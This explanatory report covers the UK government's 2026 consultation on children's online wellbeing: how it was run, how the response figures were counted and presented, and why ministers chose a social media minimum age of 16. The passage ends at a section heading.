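# The UK's 2026 consultation on children's digital wellbeing: what it proposed, how it was run and what was decided

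## What did the government announce in February 2026, and what rules already protected children online?

"Growing up in the online world" was a UK government public consultation, held from 2 March to 26 May 2026, on children's use of the internet and what technology companies should have to do about it. Consultations are a routine step in British policymaking. A government department publishes options and questions, anyone may answer, and ministers then decide without being bound by the answers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran this one under its Secretary of State, Liz Kendall. Its best-known question was whether the law should set a minimum age for social media, below which companies may not offer children their service. The press calls a minimum age of 16 "the ban". Ministers chose that option in June 2026, and the UK government's *Social media to be banned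 for under-16s in landmark government move* gave spring 2027 as the expected start.

### The announcement of 16 February

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced the plan on 16 February 2026, two weeks before the consultation opened. The details are in the UK government's press release *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026). The government meant to take some of the measures straight away and to consult the public first on others.

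The first group consisted of three changes to the law. Every AI chatbot provider would have to follow the existing rules on illegal content, which did not cover some chatbots because of how the rules define a service. Ministers could restrict children's access to online services and features through regulations, which are laws they make under an existing Act, and the House of Commons would vote on them. When a child died, companies would have to preserve the child's data unless the child's online activity clearly had nothing to do with the death.

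The government's phrase "immediate action" overstated how soon the changes would take effect. All three depended on amendments to two bills still going through Parliament, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill and the Crime and Policing Bill, so none was in force on 16 February. According to the notes at the foot of the press release, the chatbot amendment would only allow the government to impose the duty, a weaker commitment than the opening paragraphs suggest. Figueiredo and Hersey (2026), in *Tech platforms must wait for detail*, pointed out the same evening that companies still did not know when the changes would reach them, or how many of the proposals the government would carry out. For parents, the help available that day was an advice campaign, "You Won't Know until You Ask", with guidance on safety settings and suggestions for talking to children about what they see.

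The second group went to consultation:

- a minimum age for social media;
- limits on features such as infinite scroll, where new posts keep loading and the user never reaches the end of the page;
- restrictions on children's use of AI chatbots;
- limits on children's use of VPNs (virtual private networks), which route a user's traffic through another server and hide their location from websites, so that a child in Leeds can appear to be in a country without age checks;
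- a change to the digital age of consent, the age from which a child can consent to an online service's use of their personal data;
- ways of stopping children from sending or receiving nude images.

Starmer had not yet fully backed a minimum age of 16, according to Stacey's *Internet safety What the PM has announced* (2026). He also said that the government must take care not to cut young people off from "sensible, good access" to news, according to The Independent's *Starmer pledges to act in 'months not years' to protect children* (2026).

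Children's organisations welcomed the announcement, some partly because it was not yet a ban. Chris Sherwood, head of the child protection charity NSPCC, said in the UK government's press release that the measures, if they came quickly, would protect children far better than a blanket ban. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity, called them a "downpayment" and asked for a new Online Safety Act. The Children's Commissioner, the official who speaks for children's interests, welcomed action on chatbots, VPNs and infinite scrolling, and complained that the existing law left technology firms to "mark their own homework".

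### What the law already required

The existing law is the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in October 2023 and which took effect in stages. It requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children. It applies mainly to user-to-user services, where people can interact or post content that others can see. Ofcom's *Online safety rules* (2023) lists these as social media, private messaging, video sharing, online marketplaces, dating, discussion forums, review sites and games. The Act also covers search engines and pornography sites. Companies based abroad must comply if they have a significant number of British users or target the British market. According to Computer Weekly, more than 100,000 companies have duties under the Act.

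A service's duties depend on the kind of content. The UK government's *Online Safety Act: explainer* (2025) describes one set of duties for illegal material and two tiers for material that is legal but harmful to children, defined here as anyone under 18. The starting dates below come from the government's summary page *Online Safety Act* (2025).

| Kind of content | Examples | What the service must do | In force from |
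|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Child sexual abuse, terrorism, fraud, intimate image abuse | Assess the risk, reduce it, and take down what appears | 17 March 2025 |
| Harmful to children, upper tier ("primary priority") | Pornography; content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Prevent all children from seeing it | 25 July 2025 |
| Harmful to children, lower tier ("priority") | Bullying, hate, serious violence, dangerous stunts, harmful substances | Protect children in a way that suits their age | 25 July 2025 |

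The Act also lists priority offences, which are the most serious and common ones. Companies must act against illegal content involving these offences before anyone complains. They must remove other illegal content once a user reports it or they find it themselves, provided the crime has an individual victim.

Age checks were already compulsory for the upper tier of harmful content. Since July 2025, platforms that allow pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, have had to use *highly effective* age assurance to keep under-18s away from it. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, such as checking an identity document, estimating age from a facial photograph or inferring it from account data. To meet the Act's "highly effective" standard, checks must be accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and ticking a box to say "I am over 18" does not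 qualify.

These checks had visible effects within months. The UK government's *Government to drive action to improve children's relationship with mobile phones* (2026) reported that the share of children who came across age checks online had risen from 30% to 47%, and that visitors to pornography sites had fallen by a third. The second figure is weaker evidence because it does not separate children from adults who did not want to show identification, and visitors who use a VPN may not be counted as British traffic.

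Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act. It supervises companies' systems but does not order the removal of particular posts or rule on individual complaints. It writes codes of practice that tell companies how they can meet their duties, and it investigates companies that seem to fall short. In each investigation, Ofcom gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision and hears the company's reply before making a final decision, which typically takes months (Ofcom, 2026). A company that has broken the rules faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, Ofcom can ask a court to have the service blocked in the UK.

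Ofcom had used these powers by the time of the announcement, mostly against small targets. *Proposals to ban social media for children* (Woodhouse, Zayed and Lalic, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, lists fines for missing age checks of £1 million for AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, and £50,000 for Itai Tech, which runs a "nudification" site for making fake nude pictures of people. Ofcom also fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information.

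### Thirteen, by custom

The UK government's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the paper that opened the consultation, states that there was no legal minimum age for social media. A service that chose to have an age limit had to explain in its terms how it enforced that limit, and had to enforce it consistently, but the Act did not require it to use highly effective age assurance to do so. The Act required such checks for certain kinds of content, but not for opening an account. A network that only asked users to type in a date of birth could therefore be within the law.

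Most services that set a minimum age set it at 13, which is also the digital age of consent under a separate law, the UK General Data Protection Regulation. Under that law, a company that relies on consent to use a child's personal data must make reasonable efforts to get that consent from a parent if the child is under 13. The rule does not forbid children under 13 to have accounts, and it does not apply when a company uses the data on another legal ground, such as needing it to deliver the service the user signed up for.

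Children took little notice of the limit. In a 2025 Ofcom survey, which the UK government cites in the consultation paper, 81% of children aged 10 to 12 used at least one social media app or site, and 86% had their own account on a social media, messaging or video-sharing platform. Ofcom counts YouTube as social media, and YouTube is the most popular such app at every age, so the 81% probably includes children who do little more than watch videos. False ages were also common. Woodhouse and colleagues quote a separate Ofcom survey in which 34% of children aged 8 to 15 had a profile that gave their age as 16 or over. They caution that some children may not have answered truthfully or remembered correctly, though if anything children would probably under-report a lie of this sort.

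This finding is a problem for a law that relies on companies knowing which of their users are children. A fourteen-year-old registered as 18 can see what the service shows to adults. Parliament could make companies enforce the minimum age of 13 that they already claimed to have, or set a higher one, and the government consulted on both options.

The consultation also covered excessive use, which the Act had largely left alone. The Act deals with algorithms, the automated systems that choose what a user sees next, only as a way that children might come across illegal or harmful content. A feed of harmless videos that keeps a child awake until two in the morning doesn't pose that risk. The consultation paper cites research in which more than 60% of 8 to 14-year-olds had used a phone, tablet or computer between 11pm and 5am at least once in four weeks. That figure includes children who did so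 only once, and it doesn't show what they were doing. Still, rules about content could not address late-night use itself, and in January the UK government had said that it wanted to tackle features that lead to excessive use, whatever the child is watching.

### From refusal to consultation

A year earlier the same government had turned the idea down. More than 132,000 people signed a petition for a minimum age of 16, and the government replied that it was not currently minded to support one, because children benefit from being online and parents have a right to make decisions about their upbringing. In March 2025 Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, tried to raise the digital age of consent to 16. Chris Bryant, the minister responsible, resisted, partly because the Online Safety Act was not fully in force and he argued that nobody could yet tell whether it went far enough. Woodhouse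 and colleagues record both episodes. Bryant's argument was reasonable at the time, but it lost much of its force once the child safety duties took effect that July.

From 10 December 2025, a new Australian law required the social media platforms it covered to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from creating or keeping an account. In mid-January the Australian regulator announced that companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, though one child may have several accounts. The law gave British campaigners a working example to point to.

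Parents campaigning for restrictions were already well organised. Smartphone Free Childhood, a parents' movement, began in February 2024, according to *Smartphones and children's mental health* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies. By March 2026 over 180,000 families had signed its pact to hold off smartphones until at least 14 and social media until 16. Esther Ghey, whose teenage daughter Brianna was murdered in 2023, wrote to the Prime Minister in January to ask for a ban. She said Brianna had been addicted to social media, and that harmful content there had made her eating disorder and self-harm much worse.

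The Conservative opposition adopted the idea in the second week of January. The party's *Conservatives pledge to get kids off social media* (2026) promised to restrict access for under-16s, and its leader, Kemi Badenoch, argued that a ban would also free adults from rules written with children in mind. Andy Burnham, then the Labour mayor of Greater Manchester and later Starmer's successor as Prime Minister, wrote on 11 January that he agreed with much of what she was saying, in a post that Newswav's *Kemi Badenoch says Tories would ban under-16s from social media* (2026) reproduced. A week later, more than 60 Labour MPs asked Starmer for a ban.

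In the same fortnight, it emerged that people were using Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to make and share sexualised fake images of real people, including children. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. X then announced restrictions on such images, but the case was still open in October, when Ofcom began deciding whether the company had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

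On 19 January the government promised a consultation, and Kendall explained it to MPs the next day. In *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026), she said it would last three months and consider a social media ban for under-16s, overnight curfews, enforced breaks, stricter age checks and action on VPNs. Neither her list nor the previous day's press release included children's use of AI chatbots, which the government added in February. Kendall traced the plan to 2025, when the government responded to a bill from one of its own backbenchers by saying that further action would be necessary. That may be true, but the promise came one day after the news about the 60 Labour MPs, who probably influenced its timing.

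On 18 January, 42 charities, online safety groups, academics and bereaved families, including the NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation, warned in a joint statement that a ban would drive children to other parts of the internet and leave them unprepared when they turned 16. They wanted companies to enforce the age limit of 13 properly and block risky features for older children. Kendall told MPs that she was consulting because every approach had risks.

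The Conservatives saw the consultation as a way to put off the decision, and the party's *Conservatives force vote to get kids off social media* (2026) called it "dither and delay". Julia Lopez, the party's technology spokesperson, told the Commons that if the consultation ended too late for the King's Speech, in which the government lists its bills for the coming session of Parliament, MPs might have to wait 18 months for another chance to vote for a ban. On 21 January the House of Lords voted, against the government's wishes, to write a minimum age of 16 into the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. The power that Starmer announced on 16 February, which the government planned to add to the same bill, would let ministers act on the consultation without waiting for a new Act. This met Lopez's objection about timing, but left ministers to decide whether to set a minimum age and what it should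 be.

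## How was the consultation run, and how far do the answers represent the public?

DSIT published the consultation paper on 2 March 2026 as CP 1528, a command paper, meaning that ministers formally presented it to Parliament. Ministers did not name a preferred option. In a written statement the same day, Kendall promised that the UK government would explain its next steps by the summer. She added that the new powers announced in February did not prejudge the consultation's outcome.

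### What the government asked

The paper has five chapters, on how children use technology, possible restrictions, enforcement, digital skills and good-quality content, and support for families. The first four contain 51 questions, 27 of them in the chapter on restrictions. The table gives the main options as the UK government worded them.

| Option | What the government asked |
|---|---|
| Minimum age for social media | Should the law set one, and should it be 16 or lower? |
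| Digital age of consent | Should it stay at 13 or rise, and for all services or only some? |
| Risky functions | Should livestreaming, nude images, disappearing content, location sharing and contact with strangers have age limits? |
| Persuasive design and curfews | Should infinite scroll, autoplay, likes, notifications and recommendation algorithms have age limits, and should apps limit children's daily or overnight use? |
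| AI chatbots | Should they have a minimum age, limits on certain features, both or neither? |
| Age checks | Should adults complete more of them, and how could they work better? |
| VPNs | Should everyone have to pass an age check to use one? |
| Phones in schools | Should schools have a legal duty to follow the guidance on phone-free days? |
| Help for parents | What guidance and parental controls would make things easier for families? |

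Respondents could support a minimum age, a curfew and limits on chatbots together, or reject all three. The government also asked which services any new rules should cover, since "social media" has no agreed definition. It had already decided that parents and children would not be fined if a child got round the rules, and that services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message, would not be exempt.

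### How people could answer

Anyone could fill in the full survey, which contained every question and let people choose which chapters to answer. There were also two shorter surveys in simpler language, one for parents and carers and one for children and young people aged 10 to 21. Savanta, a research and polling company, hosted both for DSIT. People could also respond by email.

Open surveys are a poor guide to what the public thinks, because people with strong views are more likely to fill them in. DSIT acknowledged this in its *Summary of evidence document* (2026), and added that families from lower socio-economic backgrounds had taken part less than others. It therefore paid Savanta to put the questions from the two shorter surveys to samples that resembled the population: about 5,000 parents of children aged up to 21, and 9,017 people aged 10 to 21. Ministers call this poll "nationally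 representative".

Savanta ran the poll from 30 March to 20 May. As it explains in *Children's Wellbeing Online*, it set quotas for characteristics such as region, age, ethnicity and social grade, then weighted the results to correct the remaining differences. But the respondents came from online research panels, and Savanta recruited those under 16 through a parent, so the samples may lean towards families who are comfortable with the internet and with surveys. The poll is still much better evidence of public opinion than the open surveys. The questionnaires were the same, so anyone can compare the two sets of answers directly.

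Savanta also held seven events for young people, called Hacks, across the four nations of the UK. Savanta says each brought together 20 to 80 people aged 11 to 17, so between 140 and 560 took part in all. They had to develop proposals and argue for them, which they could not have done in a questionnaire. Eight "Youth Collaborators" aged 16 to 21 helped to design and deliver the research, according to *Children's wellbeing online* (2026), Savanta's summary for young readers. The #iWill Movement, a youth organisation that was one of Savanta's partners in the project, wrote that this was "not consultation done to young people, but genuinely with them".

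Other evidence came from a survey of teachers and youth workers, a review of existing research, and a month-long trial of restrictions with 309 families, reported in DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026). Ministers, MPs and charities held local discussions, and the government appointed a panel of academic experts. The panel first met on 5 May, nine weeks after the consultation opened and three weeks before it closed, according to the minutes in the UK government's *Expert Panel for Growing up in the Online World* (2026).

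### What the total of 116,211 contains

On 18 March, Kendall told the Commons that the government had already received more than 25,000 responses, according to *Social Media* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of debates. The final total was 116,211, which the government broke down by route on 4 June.

| Route | Responses | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey | 24,534 | 21% |
| Parents' survey | 39,116 | 34% |
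| Children's survey | 5,113 | 4% |
| Poll of parents | 5,011 | 4% |
| Poll of children and young people | 9,017 | 8% |
| Campaign emails | 33,141 | 29% |
| Other emails | 279 | under 1% |

The total includes the poll. In the progress statement of 15 June, the UK government wrote that it had heard from 116,211 people across the three surveys and the "nationally representative polls". But the surveys and polls add up to only 82,791. The rest were emails, nearly all of them copies of one campaign letter, and ministers did not mention them in that passage. Without the poll and the campaign, about 69,000 responses remain from people who chose to take part and gave their own answers, which is still a large number for a government consultation.

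The campaign letter, whose text DSIT printed, ended with a demand to "raise the age for harmful social media features to 16". The senders wanted limits for children on livestreaming, infinite scroll, autoplay, location sharing and similar functions, and said companies should have access to children only if their design was safe. They did not ask for a ban on whole platforms. One could read the letter as support for either a ban or limits on features, but it would be unfair to count all 33,141 senders as supporters of keeping under-16s off social media altogether.

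Some individuals may also appear more than once, since a parent could fill in two surveys and send the email. DSIT did not remove such duplicates from the total. The two shorter surveys had some protection against repeat entries and automated responses, but the full survey had nothing to stop a person from answering twice. Officials looked for signs of organised cheating and found none. About 93% of responses came from an internet address that appeared only once. The most from any single address was 18, and the largest clusters involved schools. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone manipulated the responses enough to change the results.

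Ministers also cited "more than 54,000 parents", a total made up of 39,116 in the parents' survey, 5,011 in the poll and 10,061 who identified themselves as parents in the full survey. The government's figure for organisations is 600, but DSIT counted 707 responses to the full survey on behalf of an organisation. Duplicates may explain part of the difference. DSIT lists the British Computer Society, for example, under both its old and new names. Of the organisations that gave their type, about a third were charities or community groups and nearly a third were schools or other places of education. Businesses and trade associations, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up 13%.

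The "14,000 children" are the 5,113 respondents to the open survey and the 9,017 in the poll. Both surveys included people up to the age of 21, and about six in ten respondents were 16 or over, so a minimum age of 16 would not affect their accounts. In the open survey, 3,687 were 16 or over, leaving about 1,400 under 16. For the poll, Savanta gives the number aged 16 to 21 as 4,981 in one place and 4,550 in another, but the combined share is about six in ten on either figure.

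On 19 April, during the consultation, Kendall appealed for more children to take part because only 6,000 had done so (Stevens, 2026, *Labour urges more young people to have say in online safety*). The open children's survey had received fewer responses than that by the time it closed five weeks later, so her figure probably included young people Savanta had recruited for the poll.

The figure of 24,534 responses to the full survey also needs caution, because it is the number of questionnaires, and almost none of the questions were compulsory. The government put this figure under its charts of answers to the opening questions, on the benefits and harms of being online, but DSIT counted 20,538 answers to the third question, on whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

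### The two headline figures

When it announced its decision, the UK government described "overwhelming public demand for action". As evidence, it said that nine in ten parents backed a ban for under-16s and that two-thirds of young people agreed under-16s should not be allowed to use "at least some" platforms. Both figures come from the open surveys. Savanta's results can be compared with the poll.

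| | Open survey | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| **Parents** | | |
| Agree that the minimum age should be at least 16 | 91% | 76% |
| Agree strongly | 82% | 47% |
| Want the legal minimum to be 16 and not lower | 85% | 54% |
| Rank a blanket ban first among three approaches | 63% | 16% |
| **Young people aged 10 to 21** | | |
| Only people aged 16 and over should use social media | 19% | 29% |
| Under-16s should be allowed on some platforms but not others | 47% | 48% |
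| Under-16s should be allowed on all platforms | 34% | 19% |

The best estimate for parents is therefore three in four, and only 12% of the parents in the poll disagreed. Ministers could have used this lower figure without weakening their argument much.

The 76% figure makes support look firmer than it was, though. When asked whether they would accept a legal minimum below 16, 41% of parents in the poll chose a lower age. Parents also ranked a ban against two narrower measures: 44% put a minimum age for the riskiest functions first, and 31% put time limits, such as curfews, first. A ban came last, although 45% included it in their top three. Many parents seem to have liked the idea of a minimum age of 16 without thinking it the best option.

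The open survey and the poll gave opposite results on another question, which asked parents whether the benefits of social media for their own child outweighed the risks. Savanta reported the answers of parents with children aged 10 to 15. Only 11% of these parents in the open survey thought the benefits were greater, while in the poll 42% thought so and 25% disagreed. The progress statement's chapter on what the government had heard opens with the 11% figure. The government correctly attributed it to the open survey, but a reader would not guess from it that more parents in general agreed than disagreed.

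Kendall made the claim about parents before DSIT had finished its analysis. On 28 May, two days after the consultation closed, she told the Sunday Mirror that nine in ten parents had backed Australian-style restrictions and that a ban was "definitely on the table", according to Nation.Cymru's *Nine in 10 parents back social media ban for children*. On 1 June the department published the data behind her claim in *Parental support for a social media minimum age of 16* (2026) and called the figures provisional.

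Those figures came from parents who had filled in the full survey, and they did not quite match what Kendall had said. Of 9,499 parents, 89% wanted a legal minimum age, which could have been 13. Of those supporters, 96% agreed that it should be at least 16. That is 8,086 parents, or 85% of those who had answered the first question. Kendall's "nine in ten" fitted support for any minimum age better than support for an Australian-style minimum of 16. The 91% figure from the larger parents' survey later supported her wording, but only for people who had chosen to respond.

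Other people who answered the full survey were much less keen than parents on a legal minimum age. With parents subtracted from DSIT's totals, about 58% of the remaining respondents wanted one and about 49% wanted it to be at least 16. DSIT also reports that 68% of those who answered a question about their work said they worked with children in an education setting. If that table is right, the full survey leans heavily towards school and college staff.

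Prolific North's *YouGov* (2026) reported that, in a YouGov poll for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, about eight in ten people supported either a ban for under-16s or forcing companies to remove unsuitable features and content. The government had offered these policies as separate options, so the combined result does not settle how far the consultation's answers represent the public. It shows support for action more than for a ban. Only 15% trusted the government to carry it out.

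*UK Under-16 Social media ban* (Barral, 2026), an article in a student newspaper, conflated two official figures when it described "a government poll" of 116,000 parents and young people, over 90% of whom supported a ban. The 116,000 included responses from every route, the 91% applied to one survey of parents, and neither number came from a poll alone. Ministers had put the two figures close together, which made them easy to confuse.

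The claim about young people combines two answers from the open survey: 19% wanted social media to be for people aged 16 and over, and 47% wanted under-16s to have some platforms but not others. That makes 66%, or two-thirds. The remaining 34% would have let under-16s use every platform.

The arithmetic and the phrase "at least some" are correct, but the total includes the 47% in the middle, who wanted under-16s to keep part of their social media. Adding them to the other side instead shows that 81% of young people in the same survey thought under-16s should be allowed on at least some platforms. The poll would have given ministers a larger total of 77% (29% plus 48%), but counting its middle group on the other side gives 67%. Neither total is a good measure of support for a ban, and the relevant figure is the 29% in the poll who supported one.

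The 29% includes people too old for the ban to cover, who were more likely to support it. Support was 40% among those aged 16 to 21, compared with 17% among those aged 13 to 15 and 18% among those aged 10 to 12. In both younger groups, a ban was the least popular of the three answers, behind letting under-16s use everything. In separate research by Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, children also broadly opposed a ban and doubted that it would work.

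Young people who chose to respond were more hostile to a ban than those in the poll, the opposite of what happened with parents. Age does not explain this, because the open survey's respondents tended to be older and older respondents in the poll were keener on a ban, which should have raised support in the open survey. Probably the parents who most wanted a ban and the teenagers who most opposed one were the likeliest to respond. A petition against the ban shows the same self-selection on a larger scale. It had 217,682 signatures when it closed on 11 August, according to UK Parliament's *Do not ban social media for under 16s*, far more than the earlier petition in favour. That total does not show that the public opposes a ban, and the 91% should be read with the same caution.

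### How the wording shaped the answers

Part of the gap between parents and children comes from the different questions they were asked. Parents were asked how far they agreed that platforms should have a minimum age of at least 16 and should not be accessible to any child below it. People tend to agree with statements that sound protective, and this one did not let parents answer "some platforms but not others". Young people could choose that answer, and nearly half did. The 76% and the 29% therefore do not measure the same thing. Many parents would probably have chosen the middle answer if they had been offered it, given how few ranked a ban first.

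Some other questions assumed the disputed benefit. One asked parents whether adults should complete age checks more often "if it means children are safer online", and 81% agreed in both the open survey and the poll. The full survey had a similar question about age checks for VPNs, "if it would prevent children using them". Someone who thinks such checks would fail, or would reduce privacy too much for what they achieve, has no obvious way to answer. High agreement shows that people would accept checks that work, but not that they expect these checks to work, which critics of the proposals doubted.

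### Twenty days from closing to decision

Ministers announced the minimum age of 16 on 15 June, 20 days after the consultation closed. In January the Conservatives had complained that the consultation was a way to delay a decision. By June, critics could more easily complain that ministers had hardly had time to read the answers.

DSIT worked fast partly because it used AI. Civil servants would normally spend months reading thousands of written answers several times to sort them by theme. Here, officials used a government AI tool called Consult to draft a list of themes, checked the themes against the responses and edited them, then used Consult to count how many responses mentioned each one. To save more time, DSIT first ran the tool at about the halfway point, on some 12,000 responses, and used the themes from that run to guide the analysis of the full set.

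Arguments that appeared only in the second half could have been missed, so DSIT had the tool flag later responses and those with a lot of evidence, reviewed any that fitted no existing theme, and checked that the early and final sets were consistent. Officials read the 279 individual emails because many came late and from organisations with detailed evidence. The risk applies to the summaries of written answers, but not to the percentages for multiple-choice questions, which only need counting. In the summaries, DSIT uses words for bands of percentages instead of giving exact figures. For example, "some" means 26% to 45% of responses, and "a small number" means 11% to 25%.

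The choice had narrowed before the consultation closed. The campaign letter thanked the government for a "binding commitment to Parliament" to introduce restrictions for under-16s, based on age or on functions, whatever else it did in response to the consultation. Ministers had by then already decided to introduce some restrictions, even though some people opposed any. Whether to set a minimum age for whole platforms was still formally open.

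In *Young People and Social Media Bans*, Atherton, Hanckel and colleagues (2026) asked what part young people had played in the debates about bans around the world. The British government did consult them, at some expense, but then chose the option that under-16s in its own poll liked least. A government may have good reasons to overrule children about their safety, but ministers did not present the decision that way and instead cited young people as supporters of action.

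DSIT wrote in the evidence summary that a consultation collects views and insights and "does not measure levels of public support for a policy option". The summary came out on the same day as the announcement in which ministers used the open surveys as evidence of public demand.

Savanta's June report recommended that any final policy decision wait for the final version, which would add the youth events, the survey of teachers and youth workers, and the review of research. The government published the June report when it announced the minimum age, the most contested choice in the consultation. This was a month before the research it had commissioned to inform that choice was complete. It published the final research on 15 July. Ministers may have seen some of the later findings in draft, and they left several of the other options until July.

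## Why did the government choose 16 as the minimum age for social media?

The consultation paper left the age open. Respondents could reject a legal minimum or choose 13, 14, 15 or 16. A minimum of 13 would have made the platforms' own limit compulsory. The government called a ban for under-16s "a key focus" in the paper, but it asked what age would be right for each restriction it listed.

### The decision of 15 June

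In the progress statement, the UK government promised to "ban social media companies from offering their services to under 16s". The ban would cover platforms such as TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and YouTube. Users aged 16 and 17 would have some of the riskier functions switched off by default.

Ministers began with the design of the big platforms, arguing that rapid uploading, recommendation algorithms and other features combine there to create dangers that other services do not have. They therefore chose to close whole social media platforms to under-16s, but only to restrict certain functions on services such as games.

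Ministers also said they had run out of patience because companies had had many chances to make their platforms safer but had not gone far or fast enough. Ofcom's research supported this view, finding that children were still coming across harmful content and that no major service had committed to changes on the scale needed. However, the child safety duties in the Online Safety Act had been in force for less than eleven months. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to speculation of a ban on social media for under-16s*, thought the real failure was that the regulator had not applied the existing law to platforms with harmful content.

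Ministers also cited the nine in ten parents who backed a minimum age of 16 in the open survey, and said a clear rule would make it easier for parents to say no. They wanted to change what people regard as normal too, and Starmer called the ban "a line in the sand" in the UK government's press release.

The progress statement's chapter on social media does not compare 16 with 14 or 15. Almost everything in it is an argument for having a ban, and most of it would equally support a limit of 15. Catherine Sebastian, head of evidence for mental health at Wellcome, a charity that funds health research, writes in *We must study how the social media ban impacts youth mental health* that Greece's prime minister has announced a ban at that age.

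### The case for 16

Campaigning parents argue that it is hard for a family to act alone. Keeping a 14-year-old off Snapchat may cut the child off from a whole class that uses it. Smartphone Free Childhood's pact addresses this by having parents hold off together, and over 11,500 schools backed it by 2025, according to a research report commissioned by the UK Government. A legal minimum would extend the same help to families at schools where few parents have signed the pact, without requiring them to organise it themselves.

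Bereaved parents told ministers about children who had encountered harmful content and developed harmful habits on social media, and said the platforms had made it hard for parents to step in. If attentive parents could not see what was happening, advice and parental controls are a weak defence. Bereaved families disagreed about a ban, though, and in January some had signed the charities' joint statement against one.

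Schools have to deal with the effects of social media, including quarrels and tiredness that begin outside school. In a National Education Union poll of its members, 90% supported a minimum age of 16, and the union reported concerns about pupils' behaviour and lack of sleep. One member of staff responsible for pupils' welfare told the union that "social media incidents take up at least 80% of my workload". The 80% figure is one person's estimate, and the poll may have the same bias towards people with strong views as the open consultation.

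In a joint letter, the National Crime Agency and the National Police Chiefs' Council argued that the online environment was now one of the main places where some forms of child sexual abuse happened, and that protection was not improving fast enough.

Medical bodies were also alarmed, though not all of their evidence points to an age limit. Steve Turner, president of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH), wrote that the digital environment of many children "is not designed with their safety, development and wellbeing in mind", a complaint that changing the design would also address. The college's submission, *Evidence from paediatricians* (2026), is based on a survey of its members and adds findings from workshops with over 300 children and young people. The Faculty of Public Health's *Growing up in an online world* (2026) applies precautionary principles where evidence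 is still emerging, and treats social media as a "commercial determinant of health", a term that public health specialists also use for tobacco and alcohol.

Some academics went further. Rafe Clayton, who teaches media practice at the University of Leeds, told the Science Media Centre that "the global evidence base supports these restrictions". Most of the researchers who commented alongside him disagreed.

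### The case for limits based on risk

Few critics of the ban defended the platforms as they were, and many, including the NSPCC, the Molly Rose Foundation and the other signatories of the January statement, wanted stricter rules for companies. The signatories thought a 14-year-old should be able to follow a favourite band without receiving messages from adult strangers. Children in Scotland (2026), a children's charity, asked the government to make companies enforce the existing age limits. It added that many young people use social media because they have few or no ways of finding support or making friends in person. A ban would take social media away without giving them other ways to do so.

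The charity Glitch was more sceptical. In its position paper, *Protecting the Children?*, it warned against proposals that arise from a "moral panic" in government and the media and that politicians present as a cure for everything, when regulators are already struggling to control large technology companies.

The industry, too, wanted rules that depended on risk. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, wrote in *Children Online* (2026) that a minimum age of 16 "is not the question that will most shape children's experience online". It thought the choice of services and functions, the treatment of AI and the quality of age checks mattered more. Its members stand to lose young users, which is a reason to discount the argument somewhat, but children's charities with no such interest said much the same.

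The consultation paper cites an Ofcom survey in which 99% of 13 to 17-year-olds named at least one benefit of being online, while 65% said it helped with friendships and 59% said they found useful information about problems they had. These figures cover the whole internet, so they do not show what teenagers would miss from losing social media alone. In the open survey, 40% of young people thought the benefits of social media outweighed the risks. One respondent wrote that it helps LGBTQ+ children feel safe, "especially when they can't come out to anyone in real life".

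Holly Bear, a researcher in psychiatry at Oxford, made the case against age limits in comments to the Science Media Centre. She argued that an age limit changes when children arrive on a platform, "not what is waiting for them when they do". If the harmful content and the algorithms stay as they are, children will still encounter them at 16, or earlier if they get round the rule.

### How the government answered the objections

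Bear's point leads to the worry about a "cliff edge", where a teenager goes from no social media to all of it on their sixteenth birthday. The government accepted the problem and responded with default restrictions, which are limits that start switched on but that the user can switch off. In June it promised these for livestreaming and contact with strangers, and in July it added overnight access, autoplay and personalised feeds.

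The default settings are only a partial answer, because a 16-year-old can switch on every feature straight away. Companies had told ministers that many children leave safety settings alone, which would make the defaults more useful than they look. Ministers also pointed to lessons in judging online information, but schools in England do not start teaching the new national curriculum until September 2028, more than a year after the ban is due to start. Updated lessons on relationships and health, which cover deepfakes and misinformation, began in September 2026.

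The government's panel of academic experts found very little direct evidence on whether teenagers would suddenly start using social media heavily when they gained access at 16, and called that fear speculative, according to minutes the UK government published. Panel members thought gradual access might do more to help teenagers learn to control their own use, though they had limited evidence for that too.

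Ministers responded to concerns about isolated children by saying that under-16s could still use the internet to learn, read the news, talk to friends and look for help. The government did not intend the ban to cover messaging services such as WhatsApp. It named the BBC's *Newsround* and a digital newspaper library for schools as sources of news. It also promised to improve access to supportive spaces and to expand sport, music, volunteering and clubs.

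This reply deals better with access to information than with the loss of company. After the ban, a gay teenager in a village can still read a charity's website but may lose a group of strangers of the same age who understand, and a youth club ten miles away is a poor replacement. The government acknowledged that online spaces matter particularly to LGBTQ+ children and promised that no group would suffer an unfair disadvantage, but in June it had not yet shown how it would keep that promise.

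Critics also feared that a ban would make children less willing to tell an adult when something went wrong. If a stranger blackmailed a 14-year-old on a banned app, the child would have to admit to having the app in order to report it. Liam Berriman of the University of Sussex, who took part in the consultation process, told the Science Media Centre that a ban could make young people's problems "less visible". The expert panel also thought older adolescents were the most likely to hide what they were doing.

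The government's chapter on social media has separate headings for the cliff edge, access to support and the danger that children will move to riskier services, but none for this objection. Ministers' best answer is their earlier decision that children and parents will face no penalty for breaking the rule. They also want parents to have open, everyday conversations with children about life online. Both should help, but the absence of penalties won't reassure a child who fears that a parent will take away their phone.

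### What research shows about the average teenager

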